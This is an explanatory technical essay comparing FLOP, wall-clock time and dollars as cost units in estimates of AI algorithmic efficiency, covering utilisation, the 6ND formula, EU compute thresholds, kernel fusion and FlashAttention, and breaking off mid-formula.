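# FLOP, Wall-Clock Time or Dollars: The Cost Unit in Estimates of AI Algorithmic Efficiency

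## How FLOP, time and dollars are related

Algorithmic efficiency measures how few resources a method needs to bring an AI system to a fixed level of performance. To estimate how much it has improved, researchers choose a performance target, such as a score on a standard test, work out the resources needed to reach it in different years, and divide the earlier amount by the later one. If a method from 2015 needed a hundred units and a method from 2020 needs ten, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Holding the target fixed separates better methods from bigger budgets, which usually arrive together. Some estimates count the arithmetic operations in a training run, others measure the time the run takes on a given machine, and others use its price in dollars. Two short equations link these units. Each unit reflects different factors, so the same history can give a different rate of progress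 in each.

In an early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the training operations that later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. For each later network, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the operations needed per training image by the number of images in the data set and by the number of passes through the data before the network matched AlexNet. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times fewer operations than AlexNet, ShuffleNet v2 (2018) needed 25 times fewer, and EfficientNet (2019) needed 44 times fewer.

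A total ratio like 44 is hard to interpret without the period it covers. For a ratio R over T years, the yearly factor is R^(1/T), and the halving time (how long the required amount takes to fall by half) is T divided by the base-2 logarithm of R. With R = 44 and T = 7, the yearly factor is about 1.72. The required compute halved about 5.5 times in seven years, or once every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months, a difference that hardly matters here. The baseline is a larger source of uncertainty. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62, and Hernandez and Brown note that stopping there would have cut the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. With a 30-fold gain, the halving time is 17 months.

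The same paper has an example of how much the unit can matter. The number of operations needed to reach a harder ImageNet target, the accuracy of a network called ResNet-50, fell tenfold in about four years. Entrants to DAWNBench, a public contest in cheap and fast training, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same target from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The two figures cover different periods and start from different baselines, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure the effect of changing the unit. But part of the gap comes from factors that an operation count leaves out, which Hernandez and Brown list as better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

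### The basic quantities

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Here, FLOP always refers to a total amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. (Many papers write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse.) FLOP has no formal, universal definition, as Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) point out in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*. Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for that research group's database of AI models, counts it as two, because chip makers do the same when they state speeds. Dividing a total in one convention by a speed in the other introduces a factor-of-two error. For language models, the total usually comes from a formula, such as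 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. Such a total is a nominal FLOP count, and it does not depend on the chip used.

A chip's peak rate is the highest FLOP/s that its maker states for a given number format, meaning the number of bits that store each number. Shorter formats have higher peak rates. For the H100, a widely used data-centre chip, NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in the 16-bit format BF16, with an asterisk that means "with sparsity", according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which documents the chips in the university's own cluster. Sparsity is a hardware feature that doubles the stated speed when the network's numbers contain zeros in a suitable pattern. The figure to use for ordinary training is the rate without sparsity, about 989 teraFLOP/s. The code behind *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale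 Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 989.4 teraFLOP/s for the H100 and 312 for its predecessor, the A100.

No real run keeps a chip at its peak rate. Chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some of the work does not divide evenly among a chip's cores. Utilisation, which papers on language models call model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the FLOP/s that a run achieves divided by the peak rate. Training of Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, reached 38–43% on clusters of H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, and its own measurements on a range of architectures ran from 30% to 75%.

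A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A cluster of 128 chips that runs for two days uses 256 chip-days, or 6,144 chip-hours, while the wall-clock time, from the start of the run to its end, is 48 hours. The amount of computing in a chip-hour depends on the chip. Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that 20 GPU-days today contain more FLOP than 20 GPU-days did ten years ago. A chip-hour figure should therefore include the name of the chip.

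### From FLOP to chip-hours to dollars

A chip with a given peak rate and utilisation does peak rate × utilisation operations each second, and 3,600 times as many in an hour. Dividing the size of the run by that hourly output gives the chip-hours:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600)

The cost of renting the chips follows directly:

dollars = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

An invented run of 1e21 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 702 chip-hours. Each chip has a peak rate of 989 teraFLOP/s, so it does 989e12 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.42e18, operations an hour. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $2,100. Wani and colleagues do the same division for real models, using a rounded peak rate of 1,000 teraFLOP/s and 38% utilisation. They estimate that making an 8-billion-parameter model by distillation, in which a small model trains on the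 outputs of a much larger one, took 8.5e20 FLOP, or 622 H100-hours. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 36 trillion tokens took 1.7e24 FLOP, or nearly 1.3 million H100-hours.

Analysts have to guess utilisation more often than any other input. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what university groups can afford to train, begins with an estimate that divides FLOP by the peak rate alone, and notes that this assumes an unrealistic 100% utilisation. The same method gives 281 chip-hours for the invented run, which is better treated as a minimum than as a forecast. When FLOP and chip-hours are both known, the equation can be solved for utilisation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes a European Commission example in which 370,000 hours on H100s amount to 6.5e23 FLOP. This implies 49% utilisation, near the top of Epoch AI's typical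 range.

The dollar equation needs a price, which depends on the market. The $3 used above is one of many possible rates. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a consultancy's survey that has since been updated, found rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour across cloud providers. The same run costs about $1,050 at the lowest rate and $4,900 at the highest. Any rental price also includes the seller's markup over the cost of supply.

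Economists of AI often combine the peak rate and the price into hardware price-performance, the peak FLOP/s that a dollar buys. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses a broader version, operations per dollar, in a two-step model. One function turns dollars into operations, and a second, algorithmic efficiency, turns operations into performance. By the equations above, operations per dollar equal peak rate × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price, which is about 4.7e17 FLOP per dollar for the invented run. This model counts utilisation as part of hardware, although better software alone can raise it, and an estimate in FLOP does not capture that improvement.

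### Changing one factor at a time

The table starts from the invented run on eight H100s and changes one thing in each row. Chip-hours and elapsed hours are rounded to the nearest whole number, and dollars to the nearest $50.

| Change | FLOP | Chip-hours | Elapsed hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: eight H100s, 40% utilisation, $3 an hour | 1e21 | 702 | 88 | 2,100 |
| A method that needs half the FLOP | 5e20 | 351 | 44 | 1,050 |
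| Utilisation rises to 50% | 1e21 | 562 | 70 | 1,700 |
| H100 price falls to $2 an hour | 1e21 | 702 | 88 | 1,400 |
| Eight A100s at $1.64 an hour | 1e21 | 2,226 | 278 | 3,650 |
| Sixteen H100s instead of eight | 1e21 | 702 | 44 | 2,100 |

Halving the FLOP halves every other column. It is the only change that affects all the units equally, and it is what most people mean by a better algorithm. The rise in utilisation cuts time and dollars by a fifth but leaves the FLOP count unchanged, so it is called a non-FLOP gain. The price cut lowers only the dollar figure.

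The A100 row shows that a cheaper chip doesn't always make a run cheaper. According to Akash Network, which sells access to rented chips, an H100 costs about 83% more per hour than an A100, which puts the A100 at $1.64 per hour. But the A100's peak rate is less than a third of the H100's, so at equal utilisation the run takes 3.2 times as many chip-hours and costs about 70% more. The A100 would match the H100's cost only if it reached about 69% utilisation against the H100's 40%.

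The last row separates chip-hours from elapsed time. In *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with less communication between machines, the formula for elapsed time is the chip-hour equation with one more divisor, the number of chips:

elapsed seconds = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × number of chips)

Doubling the number of chips halves training time and leaves the cost unchanged, as long as utilisation holds. Utilisation often falls, though, because using more chips requires more communication between them. Suppose it fell from 40% to 35% on sixteen H100s. The run would finish in 50 hours instead of 88, but it would use about 800 chip-hours and cost about $2,400. This would be an improvement in elapsed time, a step backwards in chip-hours and dollars, and no change in FLOP. In its web summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, OpenAI treats faster training as a measure of how well learning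 can be spread across many chips, which is useful to know but different from how much computing the learning needs.

### When the factors move together

The table varies one factor at a time for convenience, but a change to an algorithm usually affects both FLOP and utilisation. It alters which operations the chip performs, and some operations run much further below the peak rate than others. Bartoldson and colleagues timed ResNet-50 after replacing its large matrices with products of smaller ones, a standard way to save arithmetic. The FLOP count dropped significantly, but the network ran slower because the new version moved more data through memory and had to start more separate programs on the chip.

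In a more recent and less extreme case, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) compares new algorithms for predicting the average output of a simple neural network with running the network on many random inputs. For networks with two hidden layers, the new algorithms are better in both FLOP and wall-clock time, but their advantage is generally smaller in wall-clock time on NVIDIA's B200 chips. The paper attributes this to a small fraction of the FLOP that takes most of the time because the code runs it inefficiently in plain Python. The researchers expect that more work on the code would bring the wall-clock results much closer to the FLOP results. That seems plausible, and it means their timings depend on how well the code is optimized as well as on how good the method is.

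Some historical FLOP estimates are calculated from training time, so they depend on an assumed utilisation. When a paper gives hardware and training time but no FLOP count, analysts rearrange the chip-hour equation to estimate it. Epoch AI does this for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model whose larger version took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Multiplying by the V100's 125 teraFLOP/s, an assumed utilisation of 30% and the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1e21 FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which estimates yearly efficiency gains, also assumes 30% when it has no better figure.

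Assuming a constant utilisation is reasonable for a single model, but in comparisons across years it can make better utilisation look like algorithmic progress. Suppose two teams each train the invented 1e21 FLOP run, the earlier at 40% utilisation and the later at 50%, and both publish only their chip-hours, 702 and 562. An analyst who assumes 30% for both will infer 7.5e20 FLOP for the earlier run and 6e20 for the later one, and will report a 1.25-fold algorithmic gain in FLOP, although both runs used the same number of operations. For this reason Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture and the data whenever a paper describes them well enough.

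## Counting FLOP and what the count leaves out

For a language model, most FLOP counts come from one short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them entries in large matrices. The token count covers everything the model processes during training, so a text it reads twice counts twice. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula as C ≈ 6ND.

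The 6 comes from three calculations that involve each matrix for every token. A matrix with m rows and n columns has m × n parameters. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the matrix by a list of n numbers. This takes m × n multiplications and about as many additions, or two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes two more calculations of the same size, one to carry the prediction error back to the previous layer and one to find the change for the matrix's own entries. The total is six FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 1.7e24 FLOP, which matches the figure from Wani and colleagues in the previous section.

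Software that counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation gives 3 instead of 6. Hernandez and Brown seem to have used this convention. They list AlexNet at 0.77 billion operations per image, which comes to 8.9e16 over 90 passes through 1.28 million images. Their table of totals lists 266.1 for AlexNet, which is three times 88.7 in units of 1e15 operations, although the column heading reads "teraflop/s-days". The mismatch doesn't affect their 44-fold ratio, because they treated every network the same way, but it would matter to anyone comparing their totals with another paper's.

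Analysts also disagree about whether to count the embedding table. This table holds a list of numbers for every token in a language model's vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up each token in it. A lookup needs no multiplication, so many analysts leave the table out of the parameter count. The choice hardly matters for a large model, but it can decide the result for the small models that researchers train for experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At a width of 32 numbers per token, the table has 1.6 million entries, nearly all the parameters of their smallest model. At a width of 256, it accounts for about 13 of 29 million parameters. Leaving the table out would be wrong for these models, because they use it again as their last layer, where the chip does multiply by it.

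Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring operations with a profiler, a program that records the operations other software carries out. They run it on one small batch of training text and multiply the result by the number of training steps. Hernandez and Brown also used a software library to count operations per image and checked it against other methods. For MobileNet, the library counted 0.58 billion operations, and the MobileNet paper reported 0.57 billion. Both approaches need working code for the model, which analysts often don't have for old or secret models.

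### Working backwards from chip-hours

AI developers in the European Union now have a legal reason to estimate FLOP from chip-hours, as Epoch AI did for ImageGPT. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include training compute among the tests for which models fall under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it looks at whether a model took more than 1e23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. By the formula, a model with a billion parameters would exceed that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

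In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission lets developers count FLOP by tracking GPU use or by estimating the operations from the model's architecture, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The accuracy of the GPU method depends mostly on utilisation. If a developer assumes 40% and the true figure is between 30% and 50%, Epoch AI's typical range, the true count will be within 25% of the reported one. If the true figure is 75%, the highest that Epoch AI measured, the run used 88% more FLOP than reported.

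The annex also requires developers to count every operation equally, whatever the number format, so an operation in an 8-bit format such as FP8 counts as much as a 32-bit one. If they generate a hundred synthetic examples and train on the best ten, they must count the computing for all hundred, unless the data is public. They can leave out failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the larger model. Efficiency estimates usually count even less. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, and they note that automated searches for better architectures widen the gap between the computing for that run and the total used in development.

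### Why researchers count FLOP

Hernandez and Brown wanted to measure algorithmic improvement separately from gains in hardware, so they used a count that doesn't depend on the machine. They counted FLOP rather than memory or communication because the speed of arithmetic usually limited their own experiments.

Researchers can also recover a FLOP count from old papers, which is much harder with time or cost. Hernandez and Brown did this for translation without retraining any models. The 2014 Seq2Seq model took about 4.0e19 FLOP to train. The 2017 Transformer took 3.3e18, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq's performance about 20% of the way through training. Dividing 4.0e19 by 20% of 3.3e18 gives a 61-fold gain in three years. Comparing training times would have required running both models on the same chips.

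Ho and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, gathering more than 400 language models from the literature and their own tests. They could use the roughly 60% for which they knew the test score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. Far fewer old papers would have contained enough detail to reconstruct comparable training times.

### What the estimates found

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain came mostly from networks learning in fewer passes through the data. EfficientNet needed 4 passes where AlexNet needed 90, and it used half as many operations per image. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed one-eleventh as many passes. The results also depended on how the researchers trained the networks. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and a smoother schedule for it often raised the measured efficiency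 two- to fourfold. Hernandez and Brown list lower precision, better GPU utilisation and improved kernels (the programs that run individual operations on a GPU) among the gains their method leaves out.

Ho and colleagues estimated progress statistically. They started from a known relationship between a model's prediction error, its parameters N and its training tokens D:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

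E is the error that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. They then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both effects grow at a steady rate each year. The fit gives one doubling time for "effective" parameters and another for "effective" data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. On models from 2012 to 2023, the FLOP needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

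The only inputs to this fit are parameters, tokens, dates and scores, so a method that makes the same arithmetic run faster has no effect on it. The estimate leaves out FlashAttention, which speeds up a model without changing its output, even though the paper's introduction names it as an example of algorithmic progress. It also includes gains from better training text, which many people would not call algorithmic. If a model learns more from each token, the fit can't separate the effect of a better training method from that of better text, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

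They extrapolated their rate to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but warned that their data don't directly show a gain that large. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for it by training small models with one improvement removed at a time and measuring how much more FLOP each needed to reach the same error. At this scale, a modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that dominated language modelling before 2017. The gap grew with further training, reaching 29-fold at a lower error. Extrapolating these trends to 1.3e22 FLOP, a 2023 budget, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold, including factors of 352 from the move to transformers and 3.7 from a better balance between parameters and data.

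The 2023 budget in this extrapolation is some 60,000 times the compute of their largest transformer, which took about 2e17 FLOP by the formula. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves fixed at 1e16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a range that includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000. I therefore put more weight on the finding that gains grow with scale than on the total.

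Their profiler includes the extra operations that some newer components need, which the formula would miss, but it still counts only operations. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the count captures none of the gains from FlashAttention or from systems that spread training across many chips. It also leaves out improvements in stability. RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling the numbers inside a network, used only 9% fewer FLOP than its predecessor, but it also makes training more reliable.

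*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), a study by Patel and Han on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, directly separates the effects of data and algorithms, which the two earlier estimates could not do. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations using 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP. They counted FLOP as 6ND, excluding embeddings, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 1e19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

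Multiplied together, these would make a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their separate improvements multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all of them at once gave 7.9-fold. Multiplying gains that researchers measured one at a time will probably overstate the total.

Patel and Han's rate is about half of Ho's later restatement, which they quote as threefold a year with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho has also written that better data may explain most software progress. Patel and Han's experiments are small, though, and can't capture several kinds of gain. Every model uses the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the experiments miss gains from better tokenizers. Grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model generates text, doesn't change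 6ND. Patel and Han think model research was valuable mainly because it made very large runs possible, which a comparison at 1e19 FLOP can't measure.

| Estimate | How it counts FLOP | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Library count per image | 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6ND | 2014–2023 | 22,000×, extrapolated | 3.0× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Profiler | 2012–2023 | 3,360×, extrapolated | 2.1× |
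| Dwarkesh Podcast | 6ND without embeddings | 2019–2025 | 15× | 1.6× |

### What the formula omits or distorts

The formula covers multiplication by matrices of parameters, but a transformer also compares each token with the others in its context, the text the model can use at once. For a context of T tokens and a model of width d, these comparisons take about 12Td FLOP per token in each layer, over the forward and backward passes. The formula gives about 72d² FLOP per token for a standard layer, which has about 12d² parameters, so the comparisons add a fraction T/(6d) to the layer's count. At a width of 768 and a context of 2,048 tokens, they add 44%, or 22% if the software skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model isn't allowed to use.

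The formula also ignores the optimizer, the rule that turns the results of the backward pass into updates. Adam, the usual choice, needs only a few operations per parameter at each update, which is negligible next to the formula's six per parameter for every token in a large batch. Muon, another optimizer, needs more because it puts the proposed change to each matrix through several rounds of matrix multiplication, typically five, before each update. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is the smaller, a round takes at most 6nm² FLOP. The formula gives 6nmB FLOP for the same matrix and a batch of B tokens, so five rounds add at most a fraction 5m/B to the count. With m at 768, that limit is 1.5% at Patel and Han's batch size of 262,144 tokens, but 23% at the 16,384 tokens that Gundlach and colleagues used. A comparison based on 6ND therefore includes the tokens Muon saves but leaves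 out the extra work it does.

Recomputing activations causes a larger gap. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs. When memory is short, the software discards some of them and calculates them a second time. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total by a third, from six FLOP per parameter per token to eight. The formula leaves out this recomputation, and the Commission doesn't require developers to count it. A count from chip-hours will include it, unless the utilisation figure refers only to the model's nominal FLOP.

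The formula can overcount FLOP for models with sparse layers. A mixture-of-experts model divides some layers into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, 8 billion of them in eight equal experts, and sends each token through one expert. Each token then uses only 3 billion parameters, so a count based on all 10 billion would be about 3.3 times the correct figure.

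Even a correct FLOP count is a poor guide to the speed of a sparse model. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that sparse designs often cut theoretical FLOP by several orders of magnitude without an equally large gain in speed. In mixture-of-experts models, choosing an expert for each token takes time, and the chip can't group the work as efficiently. Designs that skip individual zeros in a matrix do worse, because on current hardware fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it. Memory traffic takes up a large part of the running time on GPUs, but a FLOP count doesn't include it.

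### When FLOP and speed give different rankings

Dehghani and colleagues compared published image classifiers by accuracy on ImageNet against three measures: FLOP, number of parameters, and throughput (images processed per second). They used the same kind of chip, NVIDIA's V100, and the same software library throughout. EfficientNet models had the best accuracy for a given number of FLOP, but Swin Transformers, which came two years later, had the best accuracy for a given throughput. At a similar FLOP count, EfficientNet was slower than both Swin and a third family, RegNet.

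Part of the explanation is that EfficientNet was designed with an automated search that aimed for a low FLOP count. Parallelism also matters. In another experiment, Dehghani and colleagues enlarged an image model by either adding layers or widening them. Measured by FLOP count, a 48-layer model looked clearly better than a wider model with a similar count. Its advantage was no longer clear in milliseconds per image, because a chip has to run layers one after another but can do much of the work within a wide layer at the same time. The measures usually agree among variants of a single design, so the choice of unit matters most when comparing different architectures.

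Estimates of algorithmic progress make that kind of comparison. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure comes from comparing AlexNet with an EfficientNet, whose designers had optimized its FLOP count. The V100 speeds are for classifying images rather than training, so they don't give the gain in training time, but they make it likely that this gain would be less than 44-fold on a fixed chip.

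## Kernels and chip utilisation: less time for the same FLOP

A training run on H100s at 40% utilisation takes two and a half times as long as it would at the chips' peak rate. Engineers can recover part of the extra time by rewriting the software without changing the FLOP count, so estimates like Ho and colleagues' leave these gains out. The possible gains depend on why the chips fall short of their peak rate.

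### Why a chip waits

A GPU stores the numbers it works on in HBM (high-bandwidth memory), a large memory next to the processor. A kernel loads its inputs from HBM into a much smaller and faster memory on the chip, does its arithmetic, and writes the results back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the A100's HBM speed as 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second and its on-chip memory speed as about 19 terabytes per second. The on-chip memory holds only 192 kilobytes for each of the chip's 108 processing units, about 21 megabytes in all, so large matrices have to pass through it in pieces.

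An operation's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it does for each byte that it moves to or from HBM. The roofline model uses this number to set an upper limit on speed:

highest possible FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory speed × arithmetic intensity)

An A100 has a peak rate of 312 teraFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, so it can reach its peak only on operations that do at least 156 FLOP per byte moved. Operations below that threshold are memory-bound, and their running time depends on how many bytes they move. The FLOP count is a good guide to running time only for operations above the threshold, which are compute-bound.

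Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers is an extreme memory-bound case. Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, so the chip moves six bytes per FLOP, which limits it to 0.33 teraFLOP/s, or 0.1% of its peak. Multiplying two square matrices of size n takes about 2n³ FLOP and moves at least 6n² bytes, an intensity of n/3 FLOP per byte. At n = 4,096 the intensity is 1,365, far more than the chip needs to reach its peak. At n = 128 it is only 43, which limits the chip to 27% of its peak.

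A few memory-bound operations can therefore take up much of a run's time. Suppose a training step has 1e15 FLOP, with 99.9% in large matrix multiplications that run at the peak rate and 0.1% in additions like the ones above. The multiplications take 3.2 seconds and the additions 3.0, which is nearly half the total, so utilisation is 52%.

Launching kernels also takes time. In ordinary PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the CPU sends each operation to the GPU separately, and each launch takes a fixed amount of time. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, measured this overhead by running BERT, an early language model, on short texts. With small batches, the running time hardly changed as the FLOP count rose, because the GPU finished each small kernel before the next one arrived. Wider layers took no extra time in this range, but additional layers did, because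 each one needs more launches.

Training uses much larger batches, and Fernandez and colleagues note that the resulting large kernels hide most of the launch overhead. This overhead matters more for small experiments. Timing models as small as the smallest in Gundlach and colleagues' study could mostly measure launch overhead. It also becomes more noticeable as chips get faster, because a faster GPU finishes its kernels sooner while the main processor takes as long as before to launch them.

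Large runs lose further time to communication between chips. Suppose a group of H100s trains a model with 8 billion parameters, and each chip processes its own 16,384 tokens per step. At 40% utilisation, the arithmetic takes about 2 seconds. The chips must then combine their proposed changes to the parameters, which come to 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Over an assumed link of 50 gigabytes per second, sending them once takes 0.32 seconds and lowers utilisation to about 34%. If twice as many chips share the same batch, each does 1 second of arithmetic but still spends 0.32 seconds on communication, and utilisation drops to 30%. Software can avoid some of this delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating.

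Distance and mismatched chips make the problem worse. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, to its other sites because of network delays and differences between the chips. The other sites were more than ten miles away, and Colossus 1 held several generations of NVIDIA chips, so the faster ones had to wait for the slower ones. *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian news report from Bug.hr, cites The Information for a utilisation of about 11%, against about 40% at rival laboratories. The 11% figure is second-hand, with no published calculation behind it. If it is right, a run there would have needed about 3.6 times as many chip-hours as the same run at a rival.

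### Fusing kernels

Kernel fusion reduces memory traffic and the number of kernel launches. Suppose a program adds a constant to every number in a list, multiplies the results by another constant, and then replaces the negative ones with zero. Run as three separate kernels, the program reads the list from HBM three times and writes it three times. A fused kernel reads each number once, applies all three operations while it is on the chip, and writes the final result. The FLOP count is the same, but memory traffic falls to a third, and so does the running time if the operations are memory-bound.

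Fusion saves less in training than in this example. The backward pass needs many of the intermediate results, so a fused kernel often has to write them to HBM anyway, as Dao and colleagues point out.

Programmers can fuse kernels by hand or leave it to a compiler. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, records a model's operations as a graph and generates fused kernels for the parts it can combine. Fernandez and colleagues tested two older, broadly similar tools on single texts in a 16-bit format. On average, TorchScript was 34% faster than ordinary PyTorch and ONNX Runtime was 71% faster. At large batch sizes the differences almost disappeared, because the GPU was then spending most of its time on arithmetic.

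### FlashAttention

Attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another, is harder to fuse. Each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The chip compares every query with every key, which for N tokens gives a table of N × N scores. The softmax function turns each row into weights that add up to one, and each token's output is the weighted average of the values.

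A standard implementation writes the whole table to HBM, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the weights, and reads them again to compute the averages. Dao and colleagues timed this on GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model, with 16 heads (separate sets of comparisons that run side by side) and batches of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each. In a 16-bit format, one layer's table takes up about 2.1 gigabytes, a hundred times the A100's on-chip memory.

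Their method, FlashAttention, never writes the table to HBM. It divides the work into tiles small enough to fit on the chip. The obstacle is softmax, which divides each entry in a row by a sum over the whole row, so the weights in one tile seem to depend on all the others. FlashAttention solves this by keeping two running figures for each row, the largest score so far and the sum so far. The steps are:

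1. Load a block of keys and values from HBM into the on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of queries, together with their partial outputs and running figures.
3. Compute the scores between the two blocks on the chip and update the running figures.
4. Rescale the partial outputs to match the new figures, add the contribution of this block, and write the outputs back to HBM.
5. Repeat for every pair of blocks.

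The result is the same as that of standard attention, apart from rounding. Because FlashAttention still compares every token with every other, it has no fewer operations to do. It actually does more, since the backward pass needs the table of scores again and FlashAttention recomputes it on the chip instead of fetching it from HBM. Dao and colleagues report these totals for the forward and backward passes together:

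| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The FLOP count rises by 13%, but the time falls by a factor of 5.7. The roofline model explains why. At 2 terabytes per second, moving 40.3 gigabytes takes at least 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, by the paper's count, would take about 0.2 milliseconds at the A100's peak rate. As Dao and colleagues made the tiles larger, memory traffic and running time fell together up to a block size of about 256, beyond which other factors, such as arithmetic, limited the speed.

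Dozens of earlier methods approximated attention to reduce FLOP, but many saved no time in practice. Up to a length of 512 tokens, FlashAttention was faster than every method that Dao and colleagues tested, including approximate ones whose FLOP grow linearly with length. Some of the approximate methods began to overtake it between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A ranking by FLOP would have put them ahead at much shorter lengths.

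How much FlashAttention shortens a whole training run depends heavily on the software it replaces. GPT-2 small took 9.5 days to train on eight A100s with the popular HuggingFace code, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, and 2.7 days with FlashAttention, a speed-up of 3.5-fold over HuggingFace and 1.7-fold over Megatron-LM. All three models ended with the same prediction error. For BERT, FlashAttention cut training time only from 20.0 minutes to 17.4, compared with the code NVIDIA had used to set a speed record. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports a gain of two- to threefold over standard PyTorch implementations. To include FlashAttention in an estimate of progress, an analyst has to decide which of these baselines represents the software people were using at the time.

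### Padding a vocabulary

A much smaller change sped up nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training GPT-style models. Its vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, and the model's last layer multiplies by a matrix with one row per token. Karpathy increased the vocabulary size to 50,304, the next multiple of 64, by adding 47 rows that correspond to no token. This adds 0.09% to the FLOP in that layer, but he reported that training ran about 25% faster.

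PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models with Accelerated Transformers* explains the effect and measures it on a server with eight A100s. The GPU handles matrices most efficiently in blocks whose sides are multiples of 64, and 50,257 is 17 more than a multiple of 64, so some memory accesses don't line up with the hardware. Padding made these multiplications nearly three times as fast.

In the same tests, a training step took 143 milliseconds with nanoGPT's original code, 113 with the FlashAttention kernel, and 87 with both the kernel and a padded vocabulary. According to nanoGPT's defaults, the original code already used torch.compile, and PyTorch gives no separate figure for its effect.

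PyTorch also says that the multiplications in the last layer had been taking most of the training time, but its own figures suggest about 35%. If padding cut the time for these multiplications to a third and saved 26 milliseconds, they had taken about 39 of the 113 milliseconds. Either the threefold figure is too high or it comes from a different measurement.

### From a faster kernel to a faster run

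The overall gain from speeding up one part of a step depends on how much of the step that part took. If a part takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole step speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

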